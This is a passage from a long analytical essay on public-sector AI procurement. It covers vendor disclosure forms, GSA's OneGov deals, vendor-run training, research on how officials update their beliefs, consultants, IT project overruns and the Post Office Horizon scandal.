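Officials also need the authority to act on what they learn. Rebecca, also a pseudonym, ran data and analytics in a city whose council had made AI reviews compulsory. When a vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she turned the product down. In other cities the reviewers had no veto, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

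Some vendors were open about their products' weaknesses. A supplier of autonomous drones explained where its drones were inaccurate, and the city kept them out of those places. After a purchase, though, vendors often provided no performance evaluations. One department wanted to know whether its gunshot detector was still working well, but the vendor offered neither results nor advice on how to get them, so the staff invented their own measures. Four interviewees described evaluating systems themselves, while seven thought that monitoring was the vendor's job. Johnson and colleagues favor evaluation by the buyer, partly because a vendor has little reason to report bad results.

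The study is small, and the researchers found the cities through personal contacts, which skewed the sample towards large ones. Smaller places probably check less. The researchers did not interview vendors, who might have complained about vague questions or impossible requests. PwC helped fund the work through a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Cities' practices have also changed since mid-2024, when three of the seven had only recently changed their procurement for AI.

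### AI that arrives without a bid

Johnson and colleagues concluded from interviews that cities get most of their AI without a formal competition, but they did not count purchases.

The simplest way to avoid scrutiny is the government purchasing card. City employees can usually spend up to a set amount without approval, and many AI subscriptions cost less than that. A procurement director explained that the limits are based on the assumption that expensive projects are the risky ones, but price is a poor guide to the risks of AI. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that recorded people without proper consent and could have passed residents' information to the vendor. Gifts can avoid scrutiny too. Palantir, a US data analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a philanthropic donation.

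Shared contracts are a second route. A city can "piggyback" on an agreement that another government has negotiated, which saves months of work. But the city also takes on the agreement's terms, often without renegotiating them, and relies on whatever testing the first buyer did.

Vendors can also add AI to software that an office already owns. The feature arrives in an update, and because nobody buys anything, nobody reviews it. Six interviewees described trouble switching off AI features in software their city couldn't do without. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uneasy about the AI notetaker. Another interviewee said their city had never bought any AI, but their colleagues said it had.

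### The one-dollar trial

OneGov, the programme behind the $1 ChatGPT offer, is the largest example of these routes. Through it, GSA negotiates prices for the whole federal government. In August 2025 OneGov added Claude at $1 for all three branches of government (GSA, 2025) and Gemini at $0.47 per agency.

Officials hear about these products from the government's own purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), and may mistake its announcements for assessments. But the announcements used sales language. GSA called ChatGPT "best-in-class", and its headline about Gemini (GSA, 2025) included the word "transformative". GSA sends officials to resellers to place orders, and one reseller, Carahsoft, advertised Claude as "responsible AI for mission-critical workflows" (*OneGov Initiative*).

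Federal agencies took up the offers quickly, placing more than 120 orders by May 2026 and making the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). GSA's acting procurement commissioner, Laura Stanton, later said that agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. That is a good reason, and a trial addresses the cities' problem of having to sign before they can test.

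Officials can use a trial to check a claim only if someone measures the results. GSA's own buying guide recommends starting with a small group of users and measuring what happens, which is very different from giving access to 3.4 million people. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected vendors to use each agency's usage records to set the price at renewal. Those records don't show whether an agency's letters were right.

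Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, argued in March 2026 that a nominal price makes a deal look low-risk while the real costs come later. She worried more about habit than about technical obstacles to changing supplier. After a year, staff have projects and routines built around one assistant, and most people would rather keep it than switch. She warned that agencies would lose their bargaining power by the time of renewal.

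The first renewals were gentler than that. From October 2026 GSA (2026) replaced the $1 ChatGPT offer with a 50% discount for 27 months on tokens, the small chunks of text by which vendors meter use. The agreement has no minimum order and no spending commitment, and it includes training. GSA's *Buy SI*, a purchasing page last updated on 25 November 2026, lists these offers:

| Product | Price | Available until | Open to |
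|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Grok for Government | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
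| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |

An agency that dislikes ChatGPT can therefore leave without a penalty, so it has kept some bargaining power. But its bill has gone from a fixed one dollar to an amount that grows with use, and GSA warns buyers that such costs can rise quickly. Tillipman's point about habit is harder to judge, because it depends on whether agencies that are unhappy with a tool actually leave.

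"SI" in the page's title stands for "super intelligence", a term that appears in none of the product names in the table, so in this case the buyer made the boldest claim. The page also lists USAi, a government platform for evaluating such tools, which charges a fee plus the cost of use. An agency that gets Gemini for 47 cents must therefore pay more to compare it properly with its rivals.

GSA says that OneGov has saved about $1.68 billion. The AI agreements account for $1.4 billion of that, or $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access. GSA didn't explain in the release how it calculated the savings, but if it compared the trial prices with list prices, it counted money that many agencies would never have spent. GSA didn't report any staff time saved.

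### Training from the companies that sell the tools

Britain has a similar arrangement for skills. In July 2025 the UK government's *New Google partnership will help rid taxpayer of ‘ball and chain’ legacy* announced that Google Cloud would "aim to upskill up to 100,000 civil servants" by 2030. The partnership also covers moving public bodies from old systems to the cloud, and the announcement's notes mention possible commercial agreements later. The announcement also repeated the claim of a £45 billion "jackpot".

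Google has a commercial interest in the result. Computer Weekly's *UK government signs deal with Google Cloud to upskill 100,000 civil servants* reported that the company had won public contracts worth at least £11.1 million since 2023, nearly £4 million of it from the department that made the announcement. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told large technology companies that if they brought their best ideas, technology and prices, they would get access to "the biggest client in the country".

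The plan has moved slowly. Three weeks after the announcement, a minister told Parliament that the government had not yet agreed with Google how to deliver the training, though it would expect the company to follow the government's own AI guidance (Parallel Parliament, *Civil Servants*, 2025). In December 2025 another ministerial answer said the partnership was still "at an early stage" (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2025). The minister defended it as a way to bring more competition into the cloud market and increase the state's buying power. In July 2026 the department's top official sent MPs a letter, published on UK Parliament's website, that listed eight measures for closing the digital skills gap but did not include the Google scheme.

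One of the eight is already running. The Government Digital Service's *Get Tech Certified* (2026) offers every public servant more than 250 free courses between October and December 2026. The 16 providers include Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and a public research centre. Staff can choose courses by topic or by vendor. The 2025 round had more than 10,000 registrations.

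Many of the courses are about the provider's own products. Government Digital Service's *Get Tech Certified Autumn 2025* (2025) lists "Implement Cloud Security Fundamentals on Google Cloud", for example. This course teaches civil servants to run Google's system more safely, which is useful if their office has already bought it, but it is unlikely to help anyone decide whether to buy the system or whether a cheaper product would do.

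The government justifies the scheme in Government Digital Service's *Digital, data and AI skills* as a way to build skills in-house and reduce reliance on contractors. Mazzucato and Collington would probably approve of that aim, since they argue that governments stop learning when they outsource the work. Someone who has configured a cloud system is also harder to mislead about cloud systems. The government has also planned its own core digital curriculum for all civil servants, so vendors are not their only teachers.

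Large training schemes rarely report whether their students have become better at buying AI. The Government AI Campus, run by the learning platform Apolitical with support from Google's philanthropic arm and the Rockefeller Foundation, had trained 500,000 public servants in 163 countries by May 2026. According to Apolitical (2026), 75% of participants said they were more confident in using AI. Confidence helps people start using a tool, but officials buying a tool also need to know when to doubt it.

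### What vendors write on the AI FactSheet

American officials have tried to get better information by asking every vendor the same questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments formed in 2023, now has more than 600 public bodies as members. It publishes the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for vendors about how they built a system, what data they trained it on and how well it performs. The Coalition keeps the completed forms in a public, searchable registry. Vendors must fill one in to join, but the Coalition's reviewers mainly check that the form is complete and leave each government to judge the answers.

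For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues collected 39 completed FactSheets as of October 2025. Two researchers independently scored the answers from 1 (little or no information) to 3 (substantive information), then discussed their disagreements. The scale came from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten officials.

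Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for. Sixteen of the 39 got the top score on intended use and its limits, but 22 got the lowest score on training data. Vendors in that group typically answered that they had used "proprietary methods", or "tens of thousands of images" without saying what was in them. Some vendors left the questions about governance blank or gave broken links.

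The answers about performance were the weakest. One question on the form asks vendors both what they measure and how well they currently do, but 21 of the 39 gave no results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. The vendors that did report results tested on their own data, and none used a public dataset that an official could have tried on a rival product. No vendor got the top score for testing.

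One of the better answers came from the maker of an internal chatbot. The vendor reported a precision score (the share of answers that were both correct and relevant to the question) of 79.5% against a target of 90%. The answer got 2 out of 3 because it didn't describe the test. Giving the figure was also a risk, because another vendor in the same collection claimed "high accuracy" with no number, and an official who skims the forms could easily prefer that claim.

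Vendors have good reasons to treat the form as an advertisement. A city may first hear of a small company through the registry, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Several answered the question about performance by describing benefits to the customer, such as cutting the time it takes to write a report by 70 to 90 percent. Others promised to "revolutionize government operations" or offered "tireless" support. Some officials encourage this. A finance specialist in a small city said they didn't care how a product was programmed, only how it would solve the problem.

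Vendors also assume that competitors will see whatever they write, because American public records laws let anyone request many government documents. This worries small firms without lawyers most. One vendor would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Many vendors also build their products on another company's model, such as OpenAI's GPT, and don't know what data went into it.

These reasons explain some of the gaps better than others. A vendor that relies on GPT may be unable to describe its training data, but it can still test its own product on permit applications or benefit letters and count the mistakes. Reporting that the tool got 372 of 400 letters right would also tell competitors little about the vendor's methods. But a competitor might quote the figure in its own sales pitch, and a lawyer might quote it in court. A vendor that publishes an error rate also risks losing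 the sale, and it has little to gain by going first if its competitors leave the box vague.

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the form works badly as a test of quality but can be a useful start to a conversation. One privacy specialist described a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the city not to use them against it. The vendor and the city then worked on improving the system. Even a vague answer gives an official something to follow up. One vendor wrote that its results "totally depend on the use case", so a city can name its own use case and ask again. Another said it controls bias through mandatory human review, so an official can ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system. If a vendor offers the sixteenth county "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", as one did in its FactSheet, the county can ask how many letters the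 vendor tested, where they came from and who judged the accuracy.

This is a sensible way to use a weak document, but it depends on an official who can think of the next question and understand the answer. Kuehnert and colleagues don't expect the form to be enough. They advise the Coalition not to base any quality certificate on it alone, and suggest that governments tell each other how their purchases turned out. Their evidence that the conversation is valuable comes from what participants told them. They did not check whether cities that used the form bought better systems than those that didn't.

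The vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues studied had volunteered for a scheme about openness, so other vendors may disclose less. But the researchers looked at FactSheets in a public registry, not confidential bids, and a vendor may put details in a bid that it would never make public.

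## Do officials believe what they are told?

An official who reads a vendor's FactSheet or watches a demonstration may believe all, some or none of it. To find out whether marketing changes beliefs, a researcher would have to question officials before and after they see the material, and ask the same questions of similar officials who don't see it. The comparison group is needed because people change their minds about AI for many other reasons, such as a news story or a new phone app.

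Suppose a researcher asks 200 officials what share of benefit letters an AI drafting tool would get right, and the average guess is 70%. Half of them, picked at random, then read the vendor's brochure. A month later the brochure readers guess 85% on average and the others guess 73%. The brochure's effect is

$$(85 - 70) - (73 - 70) = 12 \text{ percentage points}$$

The researcher would also need to test the tool, because marketing can correct mistaken beliefs as well as create them. If the tool gets 90% of letters right, the brochure has made its readers' beliefs more accurate. They could still make a bad purchase, since a tool with that accuracy can take up more of an office's time than it saves.

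No published study appears to have tested how AI marketing affects what officials believe. An Australian government trial of Microsoft's Copilot compared what staff expected with what they thought after using it, but that measures the effect of the product, not of a sales pitch. The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes from experiments with other kinds of information, and from surveys and interviews.

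### Experiments on how policymakers change their minds

The closest experiments come from development economics. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville tested 400 people recruited at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, at the two banks' headquarters and by video call. About a fifth were government staff, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry employees. The others were researchers and people who run aid programmes.

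Participants imagined a programme, such as free school meals, in a place where 90% of children were already enrolled in school. They assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects on enrolment, saw two made-up study results, and then assigned probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied whether the results included one well above or one well below the participant's own estimate. They also varied whether the results came with narrow, wide or no confidence intervals, which are ranges that indicate how uncertain a result is.

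They compared people's answers with a standard rule for combining an old belief with a new result:

$$\text{new belief} = \text{old belief} + k \times (\text{result} - \text{old belief}), \qquad k = \frac{v_{\text{old}}}{v_{\text{old}} + v_{\text{result}}}$$

Here $v_{\text{old}}$ and $v_{\text{result}}$ are the variances of the old belief and the result, which measure how uncertain each one is. The value of $k$ runs from 0, for a person who ignores the result, to 1, for a person who adopts it completely. Suppose an official thinks an AI tool saves 10% of staff time, give or take 5 points, and a large trial reports 20%, also give or take 5. Both variances are 25, so $k$ is a half and the official should now believe 15%. If the 20% came from a small pilot, give or take 10 points, $k$ would be 25/125, or a fifth, and the official should move only to 12%. An official who ignored uncertainty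 would end up believing about the same figure in both cases.

Participants moved further towards good news than towards bad. The difference in $k$ was about 0.17 after Vivalt and Coville excluded the most extreme answers, but it shrank to 0.08 in a stricter test and could have been chance. The evidence that participants also paid too little attention to the confidence intervals is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of three tests. In Vivalt and Coville's simulation, after six studies on the same programme, the typical participant would expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 under the standard rule, and would be considerably too sure of it.

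Government staff initially expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain, although they knew less about the programmes. They were not noticeably more biased than the researchers in how they revised their beliefs, but the experiment included only about 80 of them and could have missed a modest difference. Their optimism was more reasonable than it sounds, because their estimates had roughly the same spread as the results of 36 real studies of cash payments to families, which averaged 4.4 points. But each person was too sure of their own estimate. Similarly, an official could be about right about AI products in general and still be badly wrong about the one on offer.

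In the first experiment in *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They each had 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, which they could use to bid for the result of a real study. They offered 45 tickets on average, worth very roughly $36. Those who saw a result moved their estimate about a third of the way towards it on average, and they gave more weight to larger studies. But 28% didn't change their estimate and 15% moved further from the result, though rounding may explain some of this, because officials could answer only in coarse steps.

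Hjort and colleagues found no sign that the officials they studied preferred good news, so the evidence for that bias is mixed. But even without it, an official who weighs each success story sensibly will end up too optimistic unless they allow for the failures that don't appear in brochures.

The second experiment measured whether mayors acted on what they were told. Hjort and colleagues invited a random half of 1,818 mayors due to attend a convention to a 45-minute session about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap way to get more people to pay. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the towns in the comparison group were using such letters, and attending the session had raised a town's chance of using them by ten percentage points.

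This finding is encouraging for vendors as well as researchers. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation might have worked as well without any research behind it, and that they don't know how mayors would treat other sources. Their presenter had the backing of three universities and a trusted association of municipalities. Officials may be warier of a salesperson, but a salesperson can pitch to them repeatedly. Mayors may also be harder to persuade about an expensive AI system than about reminder letters, which are cheap and simple.

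### What officials say they expect from AI

In the UK's Civil Service People Survey, which ran from late September to late October 2025, 83% of Treasury respondents expected AI to change how they do their jobs over the coming years, according to Civil Service World. That figure covers one department and doesn't show whether staff welcomed or feared the change. PoliticsHome reported that nearly half of civil servants doubted they would get proper training to use AI. Someone who believed the tools worked by themselves would have less reason to worry about training.

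In May 2026 Apolitical, the learning platform behind the Government AI Campus, reported growing interest in AI among its members (Dunton 2026, *AI curiosity and climate change*). The report draws on 250 interviews, 150 polls, nearly 400 surveys and 62,000 course enrolments, according to GovInsider's *What's top of mind for public servants in 2026*. But people who sign up for courses are more curious than their colleagues, and being curious about AI doesn't mean they believe what vendors claim for it.

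Salesforce's *Connected Government Report* found that 83% of government IT workers thought they needed to do more to meet customers' changing expectations, and that only 34% of IT leaders called their technology fully ready for AI. Salesforce sells products for both problems. Less flattering findings from vendor surveys may be more informative. BriefGlance's *UK Public Sector AI Adoption Lags* describes a late 2025 survey of 1,000 UK public sector workers, connected with Appian, which sells software for automating office processes. Only 29% said their organisation was delivering on most of its AI commitments, but the workers were still optimistic about AI. People can apparently stay confident in a technology after losing confidence in their employer's project, which may explain why a disappointing pilot doesn't always deter an office from trying another.

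These surveys don't show much about where officials' expectations came from. An official who expects AI to transform their work may have got the idea from a consultancy, a minister or a relative, or from using a chatbot every day.

### Where Canadian officials got their ideas

Madan and Ashok (2025), in *Making Sense of AI Benefits*, tried to trace where officials' beliefs about AI's benefits come from. In spring 2022 they surveyed 272 people in Canada's federal, provincial and municipal governments, then interviewed 38 people, three of them from industry. They asked survey respondents how much AI would improve things like decisions, speed and services to citizens, and what drove their organisations to adopt new technology. The possible drivers included consultants, political mandates, the example of other organisations and public demand.

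Where pressure from consultants was one standard deviation higher, political pressure and the pressure to copy others were each about 0.32 standard deviations higher. The link between consultant pressure and belief in AI's benefits was only 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of the pressures studied, only public demand for better services was linked to a stronger belief in the benefits, at 0.21.

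The interviews help to explain this odd result. One adviser said senior decision-makers "read Forbes magazine and things in the newspaper" and concluded that they had to have AI too. A director of learning described consultancies and conferences that showed executives case studies, such as one about a Californian municipality that had saved 50% over three years. A provincial government employee said contractors pitched directly to political leaders, who then pressured staff. A consultant described her conversations with government customers as "a lot of educating".

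Several interviewees still thought their organisations could resist this influence. One senior official said the government knew what it wanted and kept its technology partners "on a fairly short leash". Others credited strict procurement rules. They thought consultants changed opinions mainly when they could solve a specific problem the office already had. Madan and Ashok concluded that, at that early stage, demand from the public drove officials' belief in AI more than sellers' promotion did.

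This is the best evidence that officials are harder to persuade than critics suppose, but it has weaknesses. Madan and Ashok questioned each person only once, so they couldn't see whether anyone's beliefs changed. People are also bad at judging what persuaded them, and few senior officials would tell an interviewer that marketing had convinced them. Officials' belief that the public demands AI may itself come partly from consultants, who, according to the interviews, use success stories to tell officials what citizens expect. The survey also took place months before ChatGPT appeared. Interviewees said then that copying others had little effect because hardly any governments had AI working at scale, which is no longer true.

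### Expectations that bring in money, and the certainty trough

Sociologists of technology, including Harro van Lente, have studied how a prediction can help make itself come true. Someone announces that a technology will soon do great things. Investors and governments fund it because they fear missing out, engineers treat the prediction as a target, and the money improves the technology. Moore's law is the usual example. Gordon Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals, and chipmakers then planned their research to keep up.

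A forecast that a technology will spread can come true even if the technology brings little benefit. Gartner warned software executives to settle an agent strategy within months and predicted that agents would spread quickly. If enough executives heeded the warning, the prediction would come true whether or not agents saved anyone time. Buyers don't have to believe in the product either. An official may think a chatbot is mediocre and buy it anyway because every neighbouring council is getting one and the minister has noticed.

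In *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 book about nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie compared people's doubts about the technology with their distance from the work. The people who produced the knowledge had some doubts, because they knew about the awkward test results and the assumptions. Outsiders and backers of rival technologies doubted it most. People in between, who were committed to the programme but hadn't done the technical work, doubted it least. On a graph of doubt against distance, they sit in a dip that MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

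A county's head of digital services could easily end up trusting a letter-drafting tool more than the vendor's own engineers do. The engineers have watched it fail when couples separated halfway through a claim, and the benefits officers' union suspects it will fail on everything. But the head of digital has championed the purchase and talks to the vendor's sales staff, not its engineers.

Some evidence fits the idea that users are more certain about a product than the people who make it. In Vivalt and Coville's study, researchers were less certain than the government staff who use research. In Madan and Ashok's survey, organisations that had adopted AI rated its benefits more highly than those that hadn't, while those still running pilots rated them no differently from non-adopters. But there are simpler explanations for the adopters' confidence. They may have seen the systems work, or organisations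 that were already enthusiastic may have adopted AI first. A proper test would compare engineers', buyers' and sceptics' predictions of the same tool's error rate with the measured rate.

### The rival account: consultants as cover

Officials or their ministers may have already decided to buy AI and need a respectable outsider to agree, rather than buying it because of what they believe it can do, as assumed so far. If so, the consultancy's report gives the decision authority and gives them someone to blame if the project fails, and its claims only need to look credible on paper.

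*Beyond hollowing out* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2023) argues that hospital managers are active buyers of consultancy rather than victims of clever selling. A manager can use a consultancy's apparent independence to win an argument with doctors or civil servants, or blame the consultants for an unpopular decision. Officials seem to treat advice from AI similarly. *AI-augmented government transformation* (Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen, 2025) cites research in which public servants followed an AI system's suggestion only when it matched what they already thought best.

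Kirkpatrick and colleagues studied about 125 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, between 2008/09 and 2013/14. Trusts with more managers spent more on consultants, the opposite of what one would expect if consultants were filling in for missing staff. Nine extra managers were associated with an estimated £51,600 more in consulting fees. Trusts where more of the managers were planners and analysts, who do similar work to consultants, spent less. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest that analysts may be protecting their own role. Analysts may also be able to tell when a consultant's claim is weak, which would support the view that spending depends on whether officials believe what consultants tell them.

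An earlier study of the same sector, *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2019), examined whether spending on consultants made hospitals more efficient. It covered nearly every acute hospital trust in England from 2009/10 to 2012/13, between 120 and 128 trusts. The average trust spent £1.2 million a year on consultants. The study measured efficiency with an official index that sets the national average cost of treating the same mix of patients at 100, so a trust at 110 costs 10% more than average. The analysis adjusted for each trust's size, teaching status, number of sites, local costs and previous efficiency.

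Higher spending on consultants went with lower efficiency, both in the same year and in the next. Each £100,000 went with a rise of about 0.1 points in the index. Kirkpatrick and colleagues put the loss at only £880 for each £100,000 spent, which is hard to reconcile with the index, because 0.1% of the average trust's annual spending of roughly £325 million is £325,000. In *Management consultants in healthcare do more harm than good*, a later summary reprinted by CMA Australia, Sturdy and Kirkpatrick wrote that the trusts became between 3.5% and 8% less efficient. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

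The Management Consultancies Association, the UK trade body, has claimed that clients get £6 back for every £1 they spend. Its chief executive, Tamzen Isacsson, called the method used by Kirkpatrick and colleagues flawed and argued that struggling trusts are more likely to ask for help. The researchers had tested for this and found that poor efficiency didn't predict later spending on consultants, but they accept that such tests can't establish causation. Isacsson also objected that they had interviewed no clients and had not looked at improvements in quality. They did check patients' ratings of their care, which showed no significant link with consulting, but that is only one measure of quality. The spending figures also combine every kind of project, are more than a decade old and provide no evidence about AI.

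The result makes it harder to argue that hospitals hire consultants because the advice reliably saves money. It doesn't show whether managers believed an empty promise or wanted cover for a decision, because in either case they would pay the fee and get no savings. MiP's *Management consultants make trusts less efficient, study finds* reports that the researchers mention both "artificial demand" created by selling techniques and the use of consultants to push through existing decisions.

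Repeat purchases are more suggestive. *The management consultancy effect*, a follow-up study published in 2022, found that using consultants was associated with inflated demand for them later and with lower efficiency. Poor results should make people less keen to hire consultants again, unless they had hired them for cover. But if nobody in the hospital measured the results, people who believed in the consultants would have had no evidence to change their minds.

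Better evidence would include the dates of promises and reports. If a minister promised an AI programme in March and the department commissioned a report on its benefits in June, the report didn't cause the promise. Researchers could also check whether the contract asked whether to run the programme or only how to run it, and whether any drafts show that the client asked for a more favourable conclusion. They could ask officials in confidence what savings they expect and compare the answers with the business case. If an official expects £2 million but signs a document that promises £10 million, marketing hasn't misled them about the savings.

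A more convincing test would be to give a random half of the offices about to buy an AI tool an independent report on its error rate. If beliefs drive the purchase, a report of a high error rate should make offices less likely to buy. If the decision came first, most would buy anyway. The Brazilian mayors changed their policy after learning something new, which favours the belief account, but no minister had already publicly promised reminder letters, so their case doesn't show what officials do when the decision comes first.

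Both accounts can be true of the same purchase. The Canadian contractors pitched to politicians, who then pressured their staff. In a case like that, marketing persuades the minister, while the official who commissions the report knows what it is for.

### Officials who underrate AI

Officials can also believe too little if their information is out of date. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%, so an official who concluded that agents could not yet do this kind of work was right at the time. In November 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

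Thirteen months is an ordinary length for a large government purchase. A department that wrote its requirements in October 2025 and signed the contract in November 2026 would have been relying on a figure about sixteen times too low. The index doesn't measure how often an agent gets benefit letters right, and the best agent still fell short on most of the projects, so it would need supervision. But a plan that rules out agents because they "can't do real work" is now based on old test results.

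The rule for revising beliefs shows why old evidence does this damage. Suppose the official in the earlier example, who thinks an AI tool saves 10% of staff time, give or take 5 points, got that figure from a pilot a year ago. If the official treats the pilot as current, a new trial that finds 20%, give or take 5, moves them to 15%. But a year of progress in AI should make them much less sure of the old figure. If that figure is now accurate only to within 15 points, $v_{\text{old}}$ is 225, $k$ is 0.9, and they should move to 19%. Officials who are too certain, as Vivalt and Coville's participants tended to be, will be slow to notice improvement for the same reason they are slow to notice exaggeration.

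Early failures can also mislead officials. One of Madan and Ashok's interviewees described "little boutique experiments" that governments celebrate for a few years and then drop. Another said some projects never went live because data scientists had written code that the IT department couldn't understand or considered insecure. Someone who had watched several such projects disappear might reasonably conclude that AI doesn't work in government, when the obstacle was that the data scientists and the IT department didn't talk to each other.

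Distrust of marketing can lead officials to miss real improvements in AI. The 41.3% figure appeared in a product announcement, a source that sceptical officials have learned to ignore. A vendor that promised in October 2025 that agents could take over freelance work was badly wrong, but a year later the same claim would have been true of about two projects in five. An official who rejects every such claim will avoid some bad contracts, but may also turn down a tool that would have cleared a backlog. Auditors can find a wasted contract in the accounts, whereas the harm from rejecting a useful tool falls on residents, who wait longer for their letters.

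## What do failed public IT projects show about trusting suppliers?

Officials deciding how far to trust a supplier can start with how earlier projects turned out. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) analysed 1,471 IT projects and found that they cost 27% more than planned on average. Adding a third to every budget would cover that average overrun, but it would not be enough for the one project in six that they call a "Black Swan". These projects overran their budgets by 200% on average and their schedules by almost 70%.

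The sixth of projects with 200% overruns add 33 points to the average overrun. The overall average is only 27%, so the other five-sixths must have cost about 8% less than planned on average. An official whose last five projects came in on budget has therefore learned little about the risk that the next one will go far over.

### Long tails and low bids

*Double Whammy* is a paper about chance and political intent in IT projects. *Double Whammy* (2013) puts the risk of becoming a Black Swan at 17%. If overruns followed the familiar bell curve, no more than 0.7% of projects would be such outliers. Instead, the largest overruns follow a power law:

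$$P(\text{overrun} > x) = C\,x^{-a}$$

Here $C$ and $a$ are constants that researchers estimate from past projects. Each time $x$ doubles, the probability falls by a factor of $2^a$, however large $x$ already is. If $a$ were 1, a project that had overrun by 200% would have a 50% chance of passing 400%. If overruns followed a bell curve, one of 400% would practically never happen.

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) also found that cost overruns follow a power law, and warns that managers who assume a bell curve badly underestimate the chance of a disaster. It suggests the cause is that the parts of an IT system depend on each other. If a benefits agency changes how it stores dates, for example, it may also have to change its payment software, letters and appeals system, and each of those changes can force others. Managers who keep paying for a failing project because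 they have already spent so much on it lengthen the tail of extreme overruns.

A budget can also be too low from the start because the people who set it were optimistic or dishonest. An engineer who expects the work to go smoothly leaves out time for delays. A sales director or a minister's adviser may know roughly what the project will cost but write down a lower figure to get it approved.

Even honest bids lead to overruns when the buyer picks the lowest. Suppose a county asks five vendors to price a system that will really cost £10 million. Each gives its honest estimate, which is as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of £2 million. The lowest of the five will be about £7.7 million on average, so the county can expect to pay about 30% more than the winning bid. Similarly, if five vendors each measure their tool's accuracy on a small test and the county picks the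 one with the highest score, that tool will probably be less accurate in use than it was on the test.

Honest estimating errors should shrink as a firm gains experience, so a supplier whose twentieth project runs as far over budget as its first deserves suspicion. Internal documents are better evidence that a firm deliberately understated a cost, because they can show that its own estimate was higher than the one it gave the client.

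Politicians have their own reasons to accept a low estimate. Hoskins (2025) argues in *An Old Challenge in the New Era* that they get credit for announcing exciting projects and little for the patient work that makes projects succeed. He cites an assessment in which the UK government rated only 9% of its current major IT upgrades as highly likely to succeed, though that doesn't mean the other 91% will fail.

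Besides running over budget, a public IT system can do harm by producing wrong answers that officials believe. Britain's Horizon, Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt all did this, and each ran for years.

### Horizon: an accounting system that officials trusted over people

In 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who are self-employed and run branches under contract, recorded their sales on Horizon, which calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, the sub-postmaster usually had to make up the difference.

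Fujitsu assured the Post Office that the Horizon system was robust, and Post Office managers repeated this to sub-postmasters, ministers and the courts. In 2010 one manager wrote an internal paper on why the company could trust Horizon. He later told the public inquiry that he had been asked for only the reasons to be confident. He also warned in the paper that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court.

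The Post Office could have asked for Fujitsu's records of faults. The High Court examined such records in 2019 and found that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts many times, and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". It also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's records remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Post Office could have run a simpler check without Fujitsu's help by counting each branch's shortfalls before and after Horizon arrived. A sudden rise would have meant that either the software was faulty or many sub-postmasters had started stealing within the same few months.

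Instead, the Post Office prosecuted people. Between 1999 and 2015, courts wrongly convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters of stealing, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026). From 2000, English courts presumed that a computer had been working properly unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't. This made it hard for sub-postmasters to defend themselves, because Fujitsu held much of that evidence.

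In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the prosecution had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The convicted sub-postmasters' lawyers did not see this advice until 2020. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a single judgment.

In July 2025 Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report, which covers the human impact and compensation. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes people who had to repay small sums, people who went to prison and people who died before receiving compensation. Sir Wyn was satisfied that senior and less senior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal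 had “disastrous impact on victims”*. The Post Office said in its reply, *We apologise unreservedly*, that it had paid more than £1.2 billion to 9,100 people, an average of over £130,000 each.

The rest of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report will set out who knew what and when, according to the inquiry's *End of year newsletter* (2025). Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* gave September 2026 as the earliest possible publication date and described even that as unlikely. Any division of blame between Fujitsu and the Post Office is therefore provisional.

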